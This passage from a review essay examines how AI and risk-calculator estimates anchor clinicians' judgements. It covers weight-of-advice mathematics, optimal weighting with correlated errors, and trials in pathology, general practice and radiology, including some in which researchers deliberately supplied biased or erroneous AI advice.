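Vignettes are less good at showing why doctors' answers differ. Martínez and Martínez (2026) make this point in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, about a Spanish experiment in which a patient's suggestion of a serious illness influenced doctors' diagnoses. They accept the result but argue that the cause may have been confirmation bias rather than anchoring. The experimenters had not recorded what the doctors suspected before the patient spoke, so the data can't distinguish the two. The same doubt applies to the emergency doctors who read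 "heart failure".

Martínez and Martínez propose an experiment in which some doctors would get a neutral cue, such as being told that this is the 47th patient of the day, and others would get a patient's suggested diagnosis. Half of each group would list possible diagnoses before the cue and half after it. A third group would get no cue. Researchers could also record which tests the doctors ordered, since ordering only tests that could confirm the suggestion shows confirmation bias.

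The two biases may be harder to separate than this design assumes. If selective accessibility is right, a number also makes people look for facts that fit it, so a one-sided search would not rule out anchoring. The neutral cue would still fill a gap, because the doctors in the experiments described here did not know that the number was random, unlike the German lawyers who threw the dice. The evidence that doctors follow numbers they know to be meaningless therefore comes from studies of other people.

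Written cases also leave out much of a doctor's working day. Martínez and Martínez expect time pressure, interruptions and fatigue to make bias worse in practice, but they expect examining the patient and talking to colleagues to counter it. The vignettes don't show which influence is stronger, so the 30-point gap in Iowa could be larger or smaller in a real clinic.

Estimates of how common anchoring is among doctors are even less certain. *Cognitive biases associated with medical decisions* (Saposnik, Redelmeier and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 20 studies of doctors. According to a later review, *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals’ Decision-Making*, the frequency of anchoring in the three most comprehensive studies ranged from 5.9% to 87.8%. This wide range probably reflects differences in definitions and cases more than differences among doctors. Martínez and Martínez cite a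 study in which even experts on diagnostic error often disagreed about which biases a case contained. Only seven of the 20 studies looked at errors in treatment or management. Five of them found a link with bias, but they covered six different biases, so they add little to what the Iowa experiment found about anchors and treatment.

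## When is moving towards an AI's estimate a mistake?

The loaded dice in the German sentencing experiment carried no information about the crime, so any shift towards the number rolled was an error. Clinical decision support usually provides informative anchors, and a doctor who reads an accurate risk estimate and doesn't move towards it at all is ignoring evidence. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, argues that when an anchor is useful, the problem is judging how far to adjust. To call a doctor's shift a mistake, we therefore need to measure it and compare it with a standard.

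### Weight of advice

Psychologists who study advice usually ask people for an estimate, show them somebody else's, and let them revise their own. The weight of advice is the share of the distance that they move:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

If a doctor first estimates a 20% risk, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 30%, the doctor has moved 10 of the 40 percentage points towards the AI's estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.25. A weight of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means the doctor adopted it. The anchoring index also divides a shift by a distance, but it compares two groups rather than one person's estimates before and after advice.

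The formula divides by zero when the advice equals the first estimate. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) points out that it is also unstable when the two are close. For example, a doctor who moves from 20% to 25% after an AI estimate of 22% gets a weight of 2.5. Weights above 1 mean the person went past the advice, and negative weights mean they moved away from it.

Researchers often replace such values with 0 or 1. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, a study of pathologists, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) warn that this can hide the true size of the effect. They use a version of the measure that always falls between 0 and 1 because it ignores the direction of movement. They acknowledge that this version can't distinguish a doctor who follows the advice from one who moves away from it. A doctor who drops from 20% to 10% after an AI estimate of 60% scores about 0.17, as if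 the AI had raised the estimate a little.

### The best weight

Suppose a doctor's typical error is 15 percentage points and the AI's is 10, where "typical error" means the square root of the average squared error. Suppose also that neither tends to be too high or too low, and that their errors are unrelated. The weight on the AI that makes the combined estimate most accurate is then the doctor's squared error divided by the sum of the two squared errors:

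best weight on the AI = 15² / (15² + 10²) = 225 / 325 ≈ 0.69

A doctor who estimates 20% and sees an AI estimate of 60% should therefore move to about 48%. The economists Bates and Granger suggested weights of this kind in 1969, according to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of methods for merging forecasts. The table shows the combined estimate's accuracy at other weights.

| Weight on the AI | Typical error of the combined estimate |
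|---|---|
| 0 (doctor alone) | 15.0 points |
| 0.3 | 10.9 points |
| 0.5 | 9.0 points |
| 0.69 | 8.3 points |
| 0.9 | 9.1 points |
| 1 (AI alone) | 10.0 points |

The exact weight given to the AI's estimate matters little near the best value. Any weight between about 0.39 and 1 does better than the AI alone, but a weight of 0.3 does worse.

The average weight people give to advice can be misleading, however, because they often keep their own estimate or adopt the advice outright instead of compromising. If doctors ignored the AI in half of cases and copied it in the other half, their average weight would be 0.5, but their typical error would be 12.7 points. Doctors who always chose the midpoint between their own estimate and the AI's would have the same average weight and a typical error of 9.0 points.

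The calculation assumes the AI has no constant bias. Yaniv et al. (2012) describe an estimate as the truth plus a random error plus a constant bias. Combining estimates makes random errors partly cancel, but a constant bias in one estimate carries over in proportion to that estimate's weight. If an AI developed in a specialist hospital overestimates risk by 10 points in general practice, giving its estimate a weight of 0.69 adds about 7 points to the doctor's final estimate. Someone needs to correct the AI's bias before the doctor uses the formula.

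The formula is for two imperfect measurements of the same thing, such as the percentage of tumour cells in an image. It can be badly wrong when the doctor and the AI hold different evidence about whether a patient has a disease. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. The doctor and the AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them has examined the patient and flags the disease, the patient has a 6.5% chance of having it. If both flag it and their evidence is independent, the chance is 83.1%. A doctor who estimates 6.5% and sees the same estimate from the AI should then move to 83.1%, although an average would stay at 6.5% and the weight of advice would be undefined. But if the AI had only picked up the same sign as the doctor, 6.5% would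 still be right.

### Shared errors

Doctors and AI systems often make the same mistakes, for instance because both are reading the same blurred X-ray. If C is the doctor's typical error, A is the AI's, and r is the correlation between their errors, the best weight becomes:

best weight on the AI = (C² − r × C × A) / (C² + A² − 2 × r × C × A)

With typical errors of 15 and 10 points, it gives these results:

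| Correlation between errors | Best weight on the AI | Typical error at that weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 8.3 points |
| 0.3 | 0.77 | 9.3 points |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 9.8 points |
| 0.67 | 1.00 | 10.0 points |
| 0.8 | 1.24 | 9.8 points |

As the correlation rises, the doctor's estimate adds less to the AI's, so the more accurate estimate deserves more weight. At a correlation of 0.67, which is 10 / 15, the doctor's estimate adds nothing. Above that, the best estimate is beyond the AI's, on the side away from the doctor's. *On the combination of correlated estimates of a physics observable* (2014) describes the same result for physical measurements. Going beyond the AI's estimate makes sense if the same misleading feature has pushed both estimates down, and the doctor's further, because the truth is then probably above both.

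Nobody should ask doctors to calculate this weight at the bedside. When the doctor's and the AI's errors are highly correlated, a weight estimated from past cases is very uncertain, and *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) recommends keeping it between 0 and 1. In the studies that *Forecast combinations* reviews, methods that ignored the correlations did better than methods that estimated them.

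If the doctor and the AI are equally accurate, a simple average of their estimates is still the best combination when they share errors, but it helps less. If each estimate has a typical error of 10 points, the average has a typical error of 7.1 points when the errors are independent and 8.7 points when their correlation is 0.5.

People may also take agreement between overlapping sources as confirmation, which Amin and colleagues call correlation neglect. Suppose a doctor's estimate rests on ten equally useful facts and the AI's on five of the same ten. The AI adds no information, so the doctor should ignore it. A doctor who believes the two estimates are independent would give the AI's a weight of one third, since it rests on 5 of what look like 15 facts. The five shared facts would then count twice, and the doctor's average squared error would rise by 11%, even though the AI's estimate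 is informative on its own. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists treated an AI's predictions as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

### Counting the AI twice

A doctor can also double-count the AI's estimate by looking at it too early. Suppose the doctor would say 20% unaided, the AI's estimate is 60%, and the doctor means to weight the two equally, which should give 40%. But the doctor sees the AI's estimate first, which influences how they interpret the case and raises their own estimate to 35%. They then average 35% and 60% and get 47.5%.

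From the starting point of 20%, that is a weight of 27.5 / 40, or about 0.69, where the doctor intended 0.5. The doctor can't notice the difference, since 47.5% is exactly halfway between the AI's estimate and what feels like an independent opinion. If the early look has already moved the doctor by a share p of the distance, and the doctor then deliberately gives the AI a weight w, the effective weight is:

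p + (1 − p) × w = 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.5 ≈ 0.69

Whether the doctor's revised estimate of 47.5% is a mistake depends on how accurate the doctor and the AI are. If they are equally accurate, it is 7.5 points too high. If the doctor's typical error is 15 points and the AI's is 10, it is almost exactly the best estimate, but only by luck, because the doctor would also have settled on 47.5% if the AI's typical error had been 30 points. In that case, the best weight to give the AI's estimate would be 0.2, and the best estimate would be 28%.

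Seeing the AI's estimate early might have helped the doctor in another way, by drawing attention to a swollen calf the doctor would have missed. In that case 35% is better informed than 20%. But the AI's 60% presumably already takes the calf into account, so averaging 35% and 60% still counts it twice. A doctor who writes down an estimate before seeing the AI's avoids the problem.

### How people use advice

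Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average. Pooling 129 data sets gives 39%. Researchers often compare such figures with 50%, which is the right amount to move when the two estimates are independent and equally accurate. Moving 30% of the way would be right if the adviser's typical error were about one and a half times the person's own.

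People underweight advice even when the adviser is at least as good as they are, a pattern that the thesis chapter *Context of advice* describes as robust. Collins thinks the same problem is common with AI, and cites an experiment in which people who could change ten of a statistical model's forecasts made them less accurate. When a model is much better than its users, warning them about anchoring could make their decisions worse.

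People also give some weight to advice that deserves none. In *On the inability to ignore useless advice*, Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt told people in four experiments that the advice was useless. People still moved towards it, and the effect remained after the researchers allowed for any deliberate use of the advice. The part of the movement that they attribute to anchoring did not depend on how good the advice was.

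These findings would make sense if people adjust too little for the quality of advice. Somebody who moves a third of the way towards every piece of advice gives good advice too little weight and bad advice too much. Across the pooled data sets, people gave advice an average weight of 48% when researchers described the adviser as good and still gave it 32% when they described the adviser as poor. A hospital that warns doctors that its software is unreliable for pregnant patients, for example, can't assume that they will be able to disregard its estimates for those patients.

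### Evidence that the pull is too strong

Following an AI when it is wrong does not prove that people are biased. Collins criticises an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which online workers predicted whether students would pass a course, some with help from an AI. The researchers told these workers that the AI was 85% accurate and arranged the practice cases to match, but in the main task it was right only about 60% of the time. Workers with the AI did worse than workers without it on the cases it got wrong, and the researchers called this anchoring bias. Collins points out that to avoid it, the workers would have had to ignore the AI on exactly those cases. They had good reason to trust the AI, and they did better than workers without it on the cases it got right.

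The same objection applies to counting negative consultations, where wrong advice leads a doctor to change a correct first judgement to a wrong one. Rosbach and colleagues counted a pathologist's estimate as correct if it was on the right side of 25% tumour cells, a threshold for one kind of DNA test. Suppose the true figure is 22%, the pathologist's first estimate is 20% and the AI's is 35%. A pathologist who correctly gives the AI a weight of 0.69 ends up at 30%, above the threshold. Some negative consultations will occur even when doctors use good advice properly, so researchers should weigh them against the cases in which the AI corrected an error.

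Researchers would get better evidence by randomly varying the AI's estimate for the same patient. Otherwise, a doctor and an AI may agree because the patient is obviously ill. But randomly altered estimates are less accurate than the AI's real ones, and doctors who don't know this may reasonably trust them too much. Researchers could instead choose at random between the real outputs of several systems, and tell doctors how accurate those systems are on average.

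Researchers also need to know how accurate the doctors and the AI are, and how much their errors overlap, because the best weight to give the AI's estimate depends on all three. These are hard to measure when no test can settle the diagnosis. Agarwal and colleagues averaged the opinions of five experienced chest radiologists and compared both the AI and the radiologists in the experiment with that average.

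Finally, some of the doctors should read the cases a second time without the AI. Suppose a pathologist would usually put an image at 30% but says 20% on the first reading, and the AI's estimate is 40%. The second reading will probably be nearer 30% whether or not the AI's estimate is shown, and a move from 20% to 30% gives a weight of advice of 0.5. Some of what looks like the AI's influence may therefore be ordinary variation between readings. Rosbach's 28 pathologists estimated 20 images unaided and then again two weeks later with a real AI's estimates, but had no second unaided reading. The study's measure makes the problem worse because it ignores direction, so any change between readings counts as movement towards the AI.

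Agarwal and colleagues dealt with this variation by using other radiologists' readings of the same case to correct for chance error in each radiologist's reading. In one of their designs, 33 radiologists read every case four times, once for each combination of having or not having the AI and the patient's clinical history, at intervals of at least two weeks. The radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's prediction when it was on the screen, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session.

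## How strongly does AI output pull clinicians' judgements?

In Rosbach and colleagues' pathology experiment, 28 professionals estimated the percentage of tumour cells in an image of breast or bowel tissue. Laboratories need this figure because a DNA test can miss a mutation in a sample with too few tumour cells. Pathologists usually judge it by eye because counting takes too long, and their estimates often disagree. Fifteen of the participants had more than 15 years' experience.

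The AI was a neural network trained on breast cancer images to find cells and classify them as tumour cells or others. The screen showed the percentage of tumour cells, the cells the network had marked, and some example images meant to explain the result. The network was very accurate on about half of the 20 images and made substantial errors on the rest. A ten-second countdown ran for half of the images in both the unaided round and the aided round two weeks later.

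The researchers then modelled each aided estimate as a weighted mix of the person's own earlier estimate and the AI's. The weights were 0.55 for the person's estimate and 0.44 for the AI's. So if two images had the same first estimate but the AI's estimates for them differed by ten points, the aided estimates would typically differ by about four points.

| | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
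| Average error alone | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error with the AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Weight on own first estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Weight on the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Judgements that went from right to wrong | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those judgements | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |

Estimates were about 2.4 points more accurate on average with the AI. But Rosbach's team also found that 38 of the 560 aided judgements moved from the right side of the 25% threshold to the wrong side after wrong advice, while 29 moved the other way after correct advice.

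Both results can be true because average error includes every point of error on every image, while the threshold count changes only when an estimate crosses 25%. Suppose the true figure for one image is 70%, and a pathologist moves from 45% to 57% after seeing an AI estimate of 72%. The error almost halves, but the count stays the same because both of the pathologist's estimates are above 25%. On a second image, the true figure is 15%, and the pathologist moves from 20% to 30% after seeing an AI estimate of 40%. The total error over the two images falls from 30 points to 28, but the pathologist's judgement of the second image changes from correct to wrong.

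The average error in the 38 negative consultations was 23.6 points, about twice the usual, so they were not just marginal cases. But there were so few that, even if all 38 first estimates had been perfect, these cases would have added only 1.6 points to the average error across the 560 judgements. Improvements in other cases more than made up for that.

The gap between 38 and 29 may also be due to chance. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time. It would occur more often here because 28 people judged the same 20 images, so their judgements aren't independent. The experiment is reasonable evidence that the AI made estimates more accurate, but poor evidence that it put more of them on the wrong side of the threshold.

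### The reading that nobody did

Nobody in this experiment read the images a second time without the AI. Chance errors in a first reading tend to shrink in a second one, with or without advice, and this could account for a good deal of the 0.44. Suppose the true percentages have a standard deviation of 25 points across images, and the pathologists and the AI each have a typical error of 10 points, all of it chance. If the pathologists repeated the task with no AI at all, and the researchers fitted the same model, the AI's figures would still get a large weight:

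weight on the AI = 25² / (2 × 25² + 10²) = 625 / 1,350 ≈ 0.46

In reality, a pathologist's errors aren't all chance. Tumour cells are often much larger than the immune cells around them, for example, and someone who judges by area will make the same mistake both times. If half of the pathologist's squared error came back at the second reading, the AI's weight in this imaginary experiment would fall to about 0.23. So the true influence of the AI could be well below 0.44, though probably not zero, because chance variation between readings would not have made the second set of estimates more accurate. (Practice might have, since the unaided round always came first.)

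Rosbach's team also split the estimates by the quality of the advice. The AI's weight was 0.74 when its figure was nearer the truth than the participant's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. This difference may not show that pathologists can partly tell good advice from bad. When the AI was nearer the truth, the first estimate was relatively poor, and a second attempt would tend to improve it even without help. The 0.30 is better evidence of a real pull towards poor advice, because those first estimates had less room to improve.

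### Cancer risk in general practice

An earlier British experiment was much less subject to chance variation. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, asked 157 family doctors to estimate the probability of bowel cancer in 20 fictional patients. Immediately after each estimate, the doctors saw a score from QCancer, a validated risk calculator, and could revise their answer. The screen showed their first estimate, but they had to enter a number again even if it was the same, so that nobody kept the first estimate just to save effort.

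The average weight of advice was 0.54. The doctors' first estimates differed from the calculator's by 16.5 percentage points on average, and their final ones by 6.4 points. Although the average weight was near 0.5, the doctors seldom averaged the two estimates. Like the imaginary doctors who alternate between ignoring an AI and copying it, they often did one or the other. They ignored the calculator's estimate in 29% of cases and adopted it outright in 27%. Only 12% of the final estimates fell near the midpoint between the doctor's first estimate and the calculator's.

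Most of this movement was probably justified, and the doctors who ignored the score were, if anything, more mistaken than those who moved towards it. The invented cases contained little except the symptoms and risk factors that QCancer uses, so the doctors had almost no other evidence to weigh against the score. Half the patients had a calculated risk of about 4% or less, so first estimates that were 16.5 points out must often have been far too high.

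Pálfi's team also gave half the doctors a description of the calculator, saying that it ranked patients with cancer above patients without it about 90% of the time. Once the researchers adjusted for the distance between the doctor's estimate and the score, the description made almost no difference to how far the doctors moved their estimates (0.37 points, 95% confidence interval −1.17 to 1.90). The doctors may have trusted a medical calculator anyway, or the score may have influenced them without their thinking much about its quality.

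Another trial suggests that trust does matter. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death*, 283 palliative care clinicians estimated patients' chances of surviving two weeks, saw a second estimate and then gave a final one. A prognostic model produced every second estimate, but some clinicians believed it came from an algorithm and others believed it came from another clinician. Clinicians gave it 0.12 more weight when they thought it came from the algorithm (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.18), which suggests that the number alone did not cause the shift.

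The British doctors' decisions moved much less than their estimates. *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions* (Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi, 2022) reports that they changed how inclined they were to refer a patient 26% of the time, but switched the decision entirely only 3% of the time. The Iowa doctors also changed their estimates of pulmonary embolism without changing what they would do.

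### Advice that was wrong on purpose

QCancer's scores were good advice. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested the effect of bad advice in a trial, published in *JAMA* in 2023, with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read about nine real patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive lung disease each were to be the cause. For six of the patients, they also saw an AI model's score for each disease, based on the chest X-ray.

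Three of the six scores came from models researchers had deliberately biased (PSNet, *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, 2024). One of these models gave a high score for pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over (University of Michigan, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*). About half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay that marks the parts of the X-ray behind the score. The table gives the share of correct judgements, which was 73% without AI (AuntMinnieEurope, *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*).

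| | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased models harmed clinicians' performance about four times as much as the standard ones improved it. If a hospital's software behaved like the standard model for most patients and like a biased one for the rest, clinicians who saw only the score would do worse than without it once the biased share passed about 20%, or 2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3). This assumes that clinicians would respond to rare errors as they did to frequent ones in the trial, which is doubtful because people may check less when a system is usually right.

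The heatmaps gave the clinicians a reason to distrust the biased models, since they highlighted irrelevant things such as the thin bones of patients over 80. But clinicians who saw them did only 2.2 points better on the biased cases, a difference that was not statistically significant. The scores may have anchored them, or they may not have known how to read a heatmap. Two thirds of the participants were unaware that AI could be systematically biased, so many may simply have trusted the scores. These explanations can't be separated, because the trial did not record what each clinician thought before seeing the score.

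*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a smaller trial in Pakistan, in which the advice was an argument rather than a score. The 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes, with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half got the advice unaltered, and half got advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Graders who did not know each doctor's group marked the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. They followed a scheme that Akhtar and colleagues (2025) had registered in *Trust or Verify?* before the trial.

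Doctors given the unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given faulty advice in half of the cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Because the advice was the same in the other cases, the gap in the cases with faulty advice was probably nearer 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the faulty advice was presumably larger.

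The trial shows that faulty advice can still mislead doctors after 20 hours of training. Every group had ChatGPT and took the course, so the trial can't show whether the faulty advice left doctors worse off than no advice, or whether the course helped. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 follow-up with ChatGPT-5.1, tested a remedy, but both of its groups received faulty advice, so it adds no new estimate of the harm from such advice.

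An argument may also influence doctors differently from a number. A well-written case for the wrong diagnosis gives a doctor reasons as well as a conclusion, and accepting false reasons from a usually reliable source is a different mistake from adjusting too little from a percentage. Anchoring is only one possible cause of the result, which can fairly be called automation bias if the doctors could have caught the errors with the other resources they had.

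### Mistakes the doctor would have made anyway

A doctor and an AI can make the same wrong diagnosis without the doctor having followed the AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a way to check whether the doctor did. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by GPT-4o. In some, the doctor could see Medsys AI-Clinical Assistant, which listened in and displayed a changing list of possible diagnoses with short reasons. In the others, the assistant ran in the background with its output hidden from the doctor.

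When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations where the suggestion was visible and 38.8% of those where it was hidden. Seeing the suggestion therefore accounts for at most 17 percentage points of the matches, and even that difference may be chance (odds ratio 2.08, 95% confidence interval 0.89 to 5.19). The large overlap isn't surprising, because the assistant's only source was the conversation, so both missed any symptom the doctor didn't ask about.

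Doctors who could see the assistant also had the right diagnosis among their top three more often, in 74.6% of consultations versus 62.3%. The benefit in an ordinary clinic is probably smaller, because the cases were deliberately difficult, the unaided doctors could not look anything up, and at least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant. Comparison with the hidden suggestions still separates the AI's influence from coincidence, but it can't show whether the doctors who were influenced had trusted the assistant for good reasons.

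### Experience

Three radiology studies compared clinicians with different amounts of experience. In the best known, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale from a normal result to a probable cancer. They saw a category beside each image, supposedly from a new AI system. The researchers had chosen these categories themselves, making the first ten correct to build trust and 12 of the other 40 wrong.

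In the second study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked at 20 scans of blood vessels in the brain, once with an AI's marks on suspected aneurysms (bulges in an artery) and once without. Some marks were false alarms, such as a harmless widening where one vessel branches off another.

The third and newest study, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), is the closest to a classical anchoring experiment. Twenty trainee radiologists in Ankara read 15 fictional breast imaging reports written by ChatGPT-4 Turbo and checked by two radiologists. Each report included an "AI estimated malignancy risk" as a percentage, with a short interpretation. For each case, each trainee was randomly shown either an estimate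 that fitted the experts' opinion or one that was 33 to 80 points away from it.

The table shows the share of correct judgements in each study. The mammogram figures come from *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning. The brain scan figures give the share of readings in which the clinician called a scan normal when the AI's mark was a false alarm.

| Study | Advice | Least experienced | Middle group | Most experienced |
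|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | Right | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| Mammograms | Wrong | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |
| Brain scans | None | 63.3% | 60.0% | 63.3% |
| Brain scans | False alarm | 23.3% | 46.7% | 63.3% |
| Breast reports, choice of next step | Right | 77.3% | – | 90.7% |
| Breast reports, choice of next step | Wrong | 45.3% | – | 89.3% |

In all three studies, wrong advice did the most harm to the least experienced clinicians. In the Ankara study, the harm was greatest for the invented cancers, where the junior trainees chose the right next step 92% of the time after a correct estimate but 48% of the time after a falsely low one. The most experienced readers were unaffected in two studies, but in the third, wrong categories still cut their accuracy nearly in half.

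Experience seems to matter a lot here, although legal training made little difference to the effect of a prosecutor's demand. This is probably because a mammogram contains evidence of the right answer, which an experienced radiologist can see, whereas a judge can't find the correct number of months in a shoplifting file. Readers who are more accurate alone should also give an AI less weight, so sensible use of advice would produce roughly the pattern in the table, even if senior radiologists are no better at resisting anchors.

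The junior readers' trust was also partly reasonable. Someone with no prior opinion of a system who saw it get ten out of ten cases right could reasonably estimate its accuracy at about 90%. Its accuracy on the next 40 mammograms was 70%. In Ankara, about half of the AI estimates that each trainee saw were wrong, far more than any usable system would produce. The advanced trainees noticed, and on a scale from 1 to 5 their median confidence was 1 for the wrong estimates and 5 for the right ones. The junior trainees' medians were 3 and 4.

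Neither breast study included readings without advice, so they show how much worse readers did with wrong advice than with right advice, not how much worse they did than with no advice. This matters for the Ankara juniors, who put only 44% of the cancers in the right BI-RADS group even when the AI's estimate was accurate. The brain scan study included unaided readings, but each of its figures is based on only 30 readings.

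Rosbach's team found a weaker relation between experience and reliance among their pathologists. Their reliance score runs from 0 to 1 and fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-step scale of experience, so pathologists with more than 15 years' experience scored about 0.18 lower than those with less than 5. Only two participants had less than 5 years' experience. Because the measure ignores direction, experienced pathologists would also score lower if they were merely more consistent.

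### Confidence and time pressure

Clinicians who are confident in their own judgement seem to change it less in response to AI output. Pálfi's team asked doctors for the narrowest range they were almost certain contained their estimate, and those with narrow ranges changed their estimates less after seeing the score. But the analysis did not adjust for how far the first estimate was from the score. A doctor who says "3%, certainly between 1% and 5%" usually starts closer to the score than one who says "40%, somewhere between 20% and 60%". Rosbach's pathologists also relied on the AI slightly less when they had been confident in their judgement before seeing its output, but the relation was weak and only just reached significance.

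Confidence after seeing the AI had the opposite relation, as pathologists who were more confident in their aided estimates had moved further. Average confidence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 out of 5 with the AI. Rosbach's team suggests that reassurance from the AI leads people to rely on it more, but adopting the AI's figure could equally make people feel surer.

Clinicians can't tell whether an AI's influence was good from how influenced they feel. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, a 2026 study of 185 medical students, accuracy rose for 65 students after they used an AI and fell for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did the students whose accuracy stayed the same.

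The evidence on time pressure comes mainly from the pathologists. When they had ten seconds per image, the weight on the AI's figure rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the separate measure of reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017). But hurried estimates are noisier, as the larger unaided errors in the timed condition show. In this kind of model, more noise in a person's two readings increases the weight on the AI's figure, even if that figure has no influence. The increase may therefore be partly or wholly an artefact of the missing second reading.

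The number of negative consultations was the same with and without the countdown, but Rosbach's team points out that the errors in them were about 8 points larger under time pressure. With 19 cases in each condition and individual errors that varied by 17 to 21 points, that difference could easily be chance. In experiments by Röseler's team, hurrying people did not make them anchor more on arbitrary numbers, though relying on an AI to save effort may work differently. A countdown also doesn't closely imitate a busy laboratory, where the pressure comes from the number of samples waiting and a pathologist can choose which of them to take slowly.

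## Can decision support undo an anchor the clinician already has?

Since wrong advice can pull a clinician away from a correct judgement, good advice could help one whose judgement is already off. For example, the invented doctor would have put the chance of a clot at 30%, but said 50% after being asked about 90%. A good risk calculator that showed 28% would probably bring the estimate down.

### What could correct an anchor

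The calculator helps because nobody entered the form's 90% into it. It uses the patient's age, pulse and recent travel, so it gives the same answer whatever number the form mentioned. It helps only if it is accurate for this kind of patient and the doctor gives its estimate enough weight to change their own.

Software could also show the base rate, which is how often patients with these symptoms turn out to have a clot. Doctors tend to neglect base rates, and Martínez and Martínez argue that presenting one as a deliberate anchor makes estimates more accurate. The family doctors in Istanbul who greatly overestimated the chance of breast cancer could have benefited a lot from this. The rate must come from similar patients, and the doctor still has to adjust it for the individual patient, because the base rate is also an anchor, though a better one than the doctor's original.

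If the anchor is a diagnosis, a list of alternative diagnoses may work better than a number. Seeing "meningitis" on the list may be enough for a doctor treating a patient for migraine to notice the patient's stiff neck. This works only if the list includes the missed diagnosis and the doctor looks for evidence of it. If selective accessibility is right, a list might also weaken a numerical anchor, because it brings to mind facts that fit other explanations.

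In a critique, the software points out what the doctor's reasoning leaves out, such as a cough that started days before the pain. Unlike the other remedies, this requires giving the software the doctor's opinion, which is a serious drawback because that opinion can change the software's answer.

### The direct test

A direct test would extend Brewer and colleagues' experiment on family doctors in Iowa. All the doctors would read the same case, and half would first consider a chance of 1% and half a chance of 90%. Half of each group would then see an estimate from decision support before giving their own. If the software corrects anchoring, the gap between the high-anchor and low-anchor groups' estimates should be smaller among doctors who saw the software's estimate. No published trial seems to have done this with clinicians.

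The Iowa results give an idea of what to expect. Suppose the true chance is 10% and doctors move 54% of the way towards a calculator's estimate, as the British family doctors did with the cancer risk score.

| | Estimate after 1% | Estimate after 90% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decision support | 23% | 53% | 30 points |
| Calculator shows 10% | 16% | 30% | 14 points |
| Calculator shows 80% | 54% | 68% | 14 points |

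Both calculators narrow the gap between the two groups by the same amount, because with either one, both groups move the same share of the way towards the number shown. But the calculator that shows 80% makes everyone's estimate far less accurate. A smaller gap shows only that the software's number has partly replaced the anchor, so a direct test would also have to measure accuracy.

The table assumes that the two groups trust the calculator equally. A doctor who has just considered 90% might find 10% implausible and ignore it. The British doctors often ignored the risk score, and doctors who did the same here would stay as anchored as before.

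The test should also record treatment decisions, since the anchors in Iowa changed the doctors' estimates but not what they chose to do. If the effect without support is as big as in Iowa and the software halves it, a trial would need about 350 doctors for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, compared with the 191 replies the Iowa team got.

### Random numbers and the general public

The closest match to this design is an online experiment with members of the public. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), from the British research organisation the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), reports on 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States. One group was asked whether more or fewer than 100 babies are born in the US each day, and the other was asked the same about 50,000. Participants were told that the comparison number was random. They then estimated the true figure, which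 is about 9,900.

Some participants had no help. Some could ask a chatbot based on Google's Gemini Flash 2.5, and others had to send it at least one message before answering. A final group had to consult a version that asked questions but gave no answers.

| Help available | Gap between median estimates after the two anchors | Anchoring index | Participants who finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23,600 | 0.47 | 94% |
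| Optional chatbot | 9,600 | 0.19 | 83% |
| Compulsory chatbot | 800 | 0.02 | 70% |
| Compulsory chatbot that only asked questions | 19,600 | 0.39 | 65% |

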